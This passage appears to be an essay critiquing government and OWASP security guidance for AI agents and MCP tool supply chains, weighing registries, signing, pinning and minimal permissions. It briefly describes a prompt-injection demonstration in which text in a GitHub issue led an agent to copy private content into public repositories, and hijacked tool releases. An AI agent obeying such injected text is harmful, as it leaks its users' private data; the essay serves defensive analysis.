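The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners relies on labels in several places. It tells developers to verify that outside components are up to date and come from trusted sources, and to keep a trusted registry of them, but it gives no test for which sources deserve trust. It also recommends limiting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and regularly verifying that these are still secure. Approving specific versions is better than approving a publisher, because a new version doesn't automatically inherit the old one's approval. The guidance also warns that an attacker can exploit a permission that the system checked only once, at start-up.

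These measures could still let in a release like dforge's, which was the latest version from the right source. The advice to stay up to date also conflicts slightly with waiting a day before installing. The agencies' more general advice would help more against a hijacked publisher. They say organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many organisations that connect agents to their mail or private code have presumably already exceeded these limits. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice on minimum permissions and human approval in July and recommended validating third-party tools.

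The joint guidance recommends that agents consider how trustworthy a data source is when making decisions, but models may lack the ability to do this. In experiments by Liao and colleagues, changing whether a statement came from a trusted source rarely changed what models did. The guidance also recommends writing all tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language. This recommendation has better support, since persuasive descriptions do affect which tools models choose.

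The NSA sheet advises organisations to choose supported projects and warns that many popular servers no longer have maintainers. It then points to the protocol's list of reference servers to help them find reliable integrations, although the maintainers don't consider those servers ready for production.

The sheet's account of the attack on GitHub's server is also misleading. It says that broad permissions enabled "malicious or compromised tools" to copy private content into public repositories, but in the demonstration the tools were genuine and the malicious text was in a GitHub issue. A reader could conclude that choosing an official server prevents the attack. The sheet's advice on narrow permissions and untrusted output is the better defence.

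OWASP relies on labels most heavily in its supply-chain entry. The entry calls for approved registries, signed attestations from suppliers, and signed components whose signatures are checked at installation and every start. GHAPPIER's release had a valid attestation, so verifying it would not have stopped the attack. The entry also recommends pinning, code scans and a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network, which would limit the damage from a signed but malicious tool.

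The entry is one of ten in OWASP's list of MCP risks, which is still in beta. Prompt injection and permissions that expand over time have their own entries, so OWASP does not present signing as a complete answer. OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers* (2025) emphasises minimum permissions and human oversight. SC Media, in an article produced with OWASP, summarises the guide as three principles: understand what a server can access, restrict and validate what it does, and monitor it continuously. An organisation can follow all three without knowing whether a tool is official.

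The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol have not settled what should happen when an approved tool changes, so for now each client's developers decide. The protocol's Security Interest Group has an agenda item on whether to treat such a change as an ordinary new version, a reason to ask for approval again, or a security event.
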